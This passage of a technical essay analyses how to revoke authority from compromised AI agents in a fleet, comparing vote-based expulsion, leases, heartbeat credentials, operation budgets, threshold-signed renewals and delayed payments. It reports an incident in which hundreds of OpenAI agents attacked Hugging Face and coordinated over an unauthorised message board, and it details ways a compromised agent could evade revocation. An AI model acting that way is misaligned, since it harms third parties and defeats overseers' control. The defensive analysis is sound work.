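All the protocols that count votes assume that only a few members are compromised at once. That is plausible if an attacker has to break into each agent separately. If each of seven agents has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.4%. If instead all seven share a single weakness that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding, the chance is 5%, about 13 times as high. Adding agents would reduce the first figure if they were also independent, but it would not change the second.

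Agents built on the same model may share such a weakness, because text that misleads one can mislead the others. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for several days before METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). METR found that 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the agents were in separate sandboxes, but they communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

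A group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members. If these agents had been voting on their own membership, the 700 that misbehaved could have outvoted the rest. But the agents ran no membership protocol and nobody tried to expel any of them by vote, so the incident is evidence only about the assumption that misbehaving agents will be few and independent, not about how well such protocols work. It is also a single case, and the total doesn't show how much of the misbehavior came from the similarity of the models and how much from the messages the agents exchanged.

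A fleet could reduce the shared risk by using several models. To tolerate the complete failure of any one model, each must run fewer than a third of the agents, so the fleet needs at least four models. Seven agents, for example, could be divided into groups of two, two, two and one. If a model running two agents failed, the fleet would reach its limit of two compromised agents, and one more would break the guarantee. Different models may also be vulnerable to the same text, so their failures are not necessarily independent.

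The fleet could instead repair its members regularly. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a system that restores its machines whether or not anyone suspects them. It tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within a short window. Repair also keeps the fleet at seven members, whereas each expulsion makes it smaller. But if an agent reads the same hostile document again after a restart, the attacker can mislead it again.

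Leaving expulsion to ordinary software that acts only on proof probably helps more, because text that misleads all seven models then won't cause any false expulsion requests. The agents would still share any flaw in that software, and an attacker who used such a flaw to take over the agents' hosts would also get their keys.

Once the attacker controls more members than the protocol allows for, R can't rely on even a correctly signed view. Li and Mazières's *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* points out that traditional protocols guarantee nothing in that case, and proposes an extension that limits what can go wrong. R and P can still act on evidence that doesn't depend on counting agents, such as a withdrawal signed by the agent that made the grant.

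## Authority that lapses unless it is renewed

A signed withdrawal takes effect only where it arrives, so an attacker can preserve G's access by blocking the message to R. A lease prevents this because it is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. To revoke G's permission, A stops renewing it, for example after having renewed it every ten seconds, and R refuses G when the last renewal runs out. Blocking A's messages no longer helps G, but it now harms the honest agents, which lose their own permissions if their renewals don't arrive.

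### From delivering a notice to withholding a renewal

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for workstations that keep copies of a server's files. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it that lasts, for example, ten seconds. During that time, the server may not change the file without the workstation's consent. If the workstation is unreachable, the server waits until the lease ends and then makes the change without contacting it.

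The server has a simpler method for files that many workstations read but people rarely change, such as standard commands. It regularly broadcasts a message that extends the leases on all these files. Before changing a file, it leaves that file out of the broadcast and waits for the lease to run out. It doesn't have to contact each workstation or keep a list of those that hold the lease.

A fleet can treat permissions the same way. A regularly signs renewals for the agents it still trusts and leaves G out. Each agent can carry its own renewal to R, so R doesn't need a connection to A.

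Leases depend on clocks. R decides when a lease has ended, so a slow clock at R gives G extra time, while a fast one cuts off honest agents early. Gray and Cheriton point out that if the server states the term as a duration, the clocks need only a known limit on their drift. A duration doesn't work if G carries the renewal, because G could hold it back and present it later. In that case, the renewal must contain an end time, and R's clock must roughly agree with A's.

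Renewals also cause steady traffic. If an agent makes r requests per second and renews only when it needs to, one renewal of t seconds covers about 1 + rt requests. On the V system, where Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for checking cached files by about 90%. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expires, so a longer lease would have saved little. These estimates are based on a recording of one workstation recompiling software. An agent that sends R one request an hour would save no traffic with a ten-second lease, because it would have to renew for every request.

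The worst drawback of leases appears during a partition, when R can't tell whether A has revoked G. R accepts G until the lease ends and then refuses it, even if G is honest. A partition that outlasts the leases therefore stops the whole fleet.

### Short-lived certificates and heartbeats

Short-lived certificates are a common form of lease. An issuer signs a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links an agent's name to its key, and the agent must renew it before it expires. To revoke G, the issuer refuses to renew its certificate. Every agent needs its own certificate, so shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. A thousand agents with 40-second certificates would need 25 new ones per second.

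Deochake's design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, gives agents long-lived credentials that work only with a recent heartbeat, a short signed statement that a parent agent issues at regular intervals. One heartbeat renews all the sub-agents below that parent.

Suppose A is G's parent. A has an identity key for signing its own requests, and computes two more keys from it. One signs heartbeats, and the other generates identity keys for sub-agents, including G's. R stores the public half of A's heartbeat key during setup. G's credential contains G's public key and a hash that ties G's name to A's heartbeat key. The protocol then works as follows:

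1. Every ten seconds, A signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. When G wants to push, R sends G a random number.
3. G signs the random number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
4. R checks that the heartbeat is recent, that A signed it, that G's credential belongs under A's heartbeat key, and that G signed the reply.

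R needs only the stored key and its own clock for these checks, which took about 0.16 milliseconds in Deochake's faster implementation. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded reply from G.

Let W be the greatest age of heartbeat that R accepts, h the interval between heartbeats, and ε the largest clock error. After A stops, G can keep its access for at most

W + h + ε

With the recommended ten-second interval and a W of 30 seconds, this is 40 seconds plus the clock error. For example, suppose A signs the heartbeat for period 10 at second 100 and immediately stops. R accepts heartbeats up to three periods old, so it accepts this one until period 14 begins at second 140. If A stops at second 109 instead, its last heartbeat is still the one for period 10, so G has only 31 seconds left.

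Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing the heartbeat's 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of lifetimes. The improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold, and a 40-second certificate would do as well as the heartbeat. The heartbeat's real advantage is that it takes less work, because A signs once per interval however many sub-agents it has. Heartbeats for a thousand sub-agents use about 16 kilobytes per second.

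### The 49-agent test and its gaps

Deochake tested the design on a hierarchy of 49 agents: one root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the test's settings. The lowest level lost access no later than the others, so the delays did not add up from one level to the next. In a separate three-level test, the lowest agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of 8. Clock error or the timing of the test may explain the difference.

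Agents can do damage even in the short time before their authority lapses. In another test, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini made 48 tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after their orchestrator stopped, and none after that. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour.

These tests stopped the root agent but did not include a coordinator that resisted. The published procedure checks only one parent's heartbeat, so a compromised coordinator could keep signing heartbeats after the root had stopped, and the agents below it would still pass. To prevent this, R has to require a fresh heartbeat from every agent between the requester and the root. Deochake notes that the number of signatures to verify grows with the hierarchy's depth, which suggests that the full design does this.

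Removing one sub-agent while keeping the others is harder than the design assumes. If B is the parent of D and F and wants to revoke only F, it stops sending heartbeats to F. But the heartbeat it still sends to D contains nothing specific to D. If D forwards its copy to F, F can attach it to its own credential and pass every check. An attacker who can read D's requests to R could also copy the heartbeat from them. The design also allows agents to spread heartbeats by gossip, which would deliver them to F automatically. B could prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each sub-agent that includes the sub-agent's name. Signing one takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so signing a thousand would take about 50 milliseconds.

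The design also assumes that the root is uncompromised and has no offline remedy for a stolen heartbeat key. Deochake recommends keeping the heartbeat key in secure hardware that signs messages without revealing the key, and argues that misusing the key would then require a physical or side-channel attack.

That seems too optimistic. An attacker who controls A's software could request a new heartbeat from the hardware every ten seconds. Cutting A's power would at least end this, but it would not stop someone from using a stolen copy of the key elsewhere. The hardware would also have to protect A's identity key, because anyone who has it can compute the heartbeat key and the keys of A's sub-agents.

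### When heartbeats fail to arrive

Losing an occasional heartbeat does little harm, because an agent has to miss several in a row before R refuses its requests. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, R wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending each heartbeat by two independent paths reduced this to 0.01%. Gossip worked badly when each agent forwarded heartbeats to only three others, because about 11% of the agents were never connected to the source. When each agent forwarded them to five others, R wrongly refused no requests.

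A can also sign and hand out heartbeats in advance. Handing out three periods' worth also reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01%. But if A then revokes G, G can still use the heartbeats it holds, which extends its access by as much as 30 seconds at the recommended interval. Clock errors can also extend access. When R's clock was 30 seconds slow, the measured limit rose from 40 seconds to 70.

For machines without reliable clocks, Deochake proposes numbering the heartbeats. R accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last one R saw, but not by more than a set amount. This rule seems unsafe against an agent that saves heartbeats. If G had collected heartbeats 11 to 50 without contacting R, it could present them one at a time long after A had stopped issuing them, unless another agent had already shown R a higher number.

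Deochake also claims that the freshness check is an eventually perfect failure detector. Such a detector must eventually suspect every crashed process permanently and stop suspecting every working one. In the paper's version, a revoked parent counts as crashed, and wrongful suspicions end once the clocks have stabilised.

The same paper's threat model contradicts this. In that model, an attacker can partition the network for any length of time, and R cannot distinguish a revoked parent from one whose heartbeats don't get through. If A is honest but a partition never ends, R suspects A forever, however accurate the clocks are. The claim holds only if heartbeats eventually arrive on time, which is an assumption about the network. The other half of the definition fails if a key is stolen, because R then never suspects the revoked parent. The 40-second limit still holds during a partition because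 it doesn't depend on the claim about honest parents, but there is no guarantee that honest agents will eventually be able to work.

### Limiting operations instead of time

An agent can do a great deal in 40 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead of time. Each credential allows n operations, after which the agent must ask an authority for a new credential. The authority refuses if it has revoked the permission. An agent that had used k operations when its permission was revoked can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works.

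Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation divided into time steps called ticks. One agent performed 100 operations per tick, and the authority revoked its permission at the start:

| Method | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its permission every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
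| Budget of 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The simulated agent worked at a constant pace, so these results confirm that the program follows the formulas but are weak evidence about real systems. The 120-fold difference between the lease and the budget also has a drawback, because an honest agent at this speed would use up 120 budgets and need 120 renewals during one 60-tick lease. In another scenario, Parakhin reports a 184-fold reduction, but the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not expire.

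Budgets work less well for slow agents. In a third scenario, ten agents each acted about once every two ticks. They performed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations with budgets of 60 and 29.9 with a lease of 120 ticks. A budget alone has no deadline, so an agent that pushes once a day could use its last 50 operations over 50 days. It makes sense to combine a budget with a lease, so that a permission ends after 40 seconds or 50 operations, whichever comes first.

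The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an attacker who controls 50 agents, each with a budget of 50, can perform 2,500 unauthorised operations. G could get the same effect by creating sub-agents, unless their budgets are deducted from its own.

In the simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations, but a compromised G would not keep count, so R and P have to do it instead. If each allows the full 50 operations, G gets 100. A counter shared by R and P could require consensus, as a shared account can, so A should divide the 50 in advance, for example into 40 pushes at R and 10 payments at P.

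Parakhin acknowledges that the number of operations doesn't measure their effect, since an attacker can choose the most harmful ones. One large payment could empty the fleet's account, so a budget for P should limit the amount of money as well as the number of payments.

The proposal assumes a central authority, but A could renew the budgets for its own grants. If a partition cut G off from A, G could use up its current budget and would then have to stop.

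### Renewals that several peers must sign

If a single party renews an agent's permission, an attacker who takes over that party can renew it forever. If that party crashes, every agent that depends on it stops. A group can reduce both risks by requiring several members to sign each renewal.

Luo, Kong and colleagues (2004), in *URSA*, designed such a system for mobile ad hoc networks, in which wireless devices pass on each other's traffic without base stations. Each device carries a ticket with its identifier, its public key, a start time and an end time. Devices refuse to exchange traffic with anyone whose ticket has expired. Renewal takes three steps:

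1. Before its ticket expires, a device asks its neighbours for a new one.
2. Each neighbour has been watching the device's behaviour and responds only if it has seen nothing wrong.
3. If at least k neighbours respond, their contributions combine into one valid signature on the new ticket.

The last step uses threshold cryptography, which divides a signing key into shares so that any k holders, but no fewer, can sign together. No device has the whole key, so no single device controls who stays in the network.

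This reverses the arithmetic of expulsion votes, because the group needs signatures to keep a member instead of to remove one. Suppose each of the seven agents has a share of the key, and F and G are compromised. They sign for each other and refuse to sign for D:

| Signatures required | Honest agents G must still deceive | Honest agents D can do without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
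| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

Each agent's own signature counts toward its renewal here. If renewal requires two signatures, F and G can keep each other in the fleet indefinitely. Requiring five prevents this, but D then loses its permissions as soon as one other honest agent is unreachable. Three or four seems a reasonable compromise for this fleet.

Luo and colleagues assume that fewer than k malicious devices work together. A weaker version of this assumption applies the limit only within each fixed-length period, because the system regularly refreshes the signing function. Luo and colleagues also use the same k throughout the network. A rule based on the majority of a device's neighbours would adapt to local conditions, but attackers could exploit the changing threshold.

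The neighbours' judgement depends on the quality of their observations. Luo and colleagues found that monitoring stops being effective when devices move too fast. A fleet has a similar problem with agents that have just started, since their peers have seen little of their behaviour. If hostile text misled several agents into believing that G was behaving well, G would also get the signatures it needs.

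The signature scheme URSA relies on is also insecure, according to *On the Insecurity of Proactive RSA* (Jarecki and Saxena, 2010). A small fleet doesn't need a scheme of this kind, because R can easily check three or four ordinary signatures on each renewal. Separate signatures take more space than one combined signature, but they let R see which agents signed.

### Delaying the action until a revocation can catch up

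Leases and budgets limit what G can do after A stops renewing its permissions, but they don't cancel a payment that P accepted before the alarm. P could hold large payments for a fixed time before carrying them out, and drop any whose authority is withdrawn during that time.

Ramil and colleagues apply this idea to a ledger, a shared record that many machines keep in an agreed order, as in a blockchain. The machines add entries in batches called blocks, and an entry becomes final when they can no longer reverse it. Let Δ be the number of blocks that an action must wait and λ the number that a revocation needs to become final. If the action enters the ledger at block 0, a revocation submitted at block r is final in time if

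r + λ < Δ

In their example, Alice owns a trading agent that may be running an altered model. The agent has submitted a $50,000 trade, which must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Revocations take about 20 blocks to become final:

| Revocation submitted | Revocation final | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | Block 25 | The ledger rejects the trade |
| Block 43 | Block 63 | The ledger rejects the trade |
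| Block 44 | Block 64 | Too late to guarantee rejection |
| Block 50 | Block 70 | The trade may go through |

Alice therefore has a little under nine minutes to submit her revocation. The proof by Ramil and colleagues is too broad here. It covers revocations submitted at any point up to block 64, but they warn in their own example that a revocation at block 50 might lose the race. The stated result is still sound because it guarantees success only for revocations submitted before the waiting period begins.

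The nine-minute wait also works only if the revocation reaches the ledger promptly. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can delay messages, and agreement on the order of entries doesn't ensure that a blocked message becomes an entry. An attacker who holds up Alice's revocation for 44 blocks can still succeed. A longer wait makes this harder and leaves more time to notice the problem, but also delays every honest trade.

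Only trades above $10,000 have to wait in the example. A compromised agent could make five trades of $10,000 each and move the same $50,000 without delay. The threshold should therefore apply to the agent's total over a period, not to each trade.

A ledger removes the need for a single coordinator, but the machines that maintain it must reach consensus. Ramil and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of them are faulty. If a partition stops the ledger from adding blocks, both the trade and the revocation have to wait, so the delay doesn't favor the trade. This protection is lost if P runs outside the ledger and waits 13 minutes by its own clock, because a partition could delay the revocation until P's timer has run out and the payment has gone through. P should release the payment only after it has seen the ledger reach block 64 and found no revocation there.
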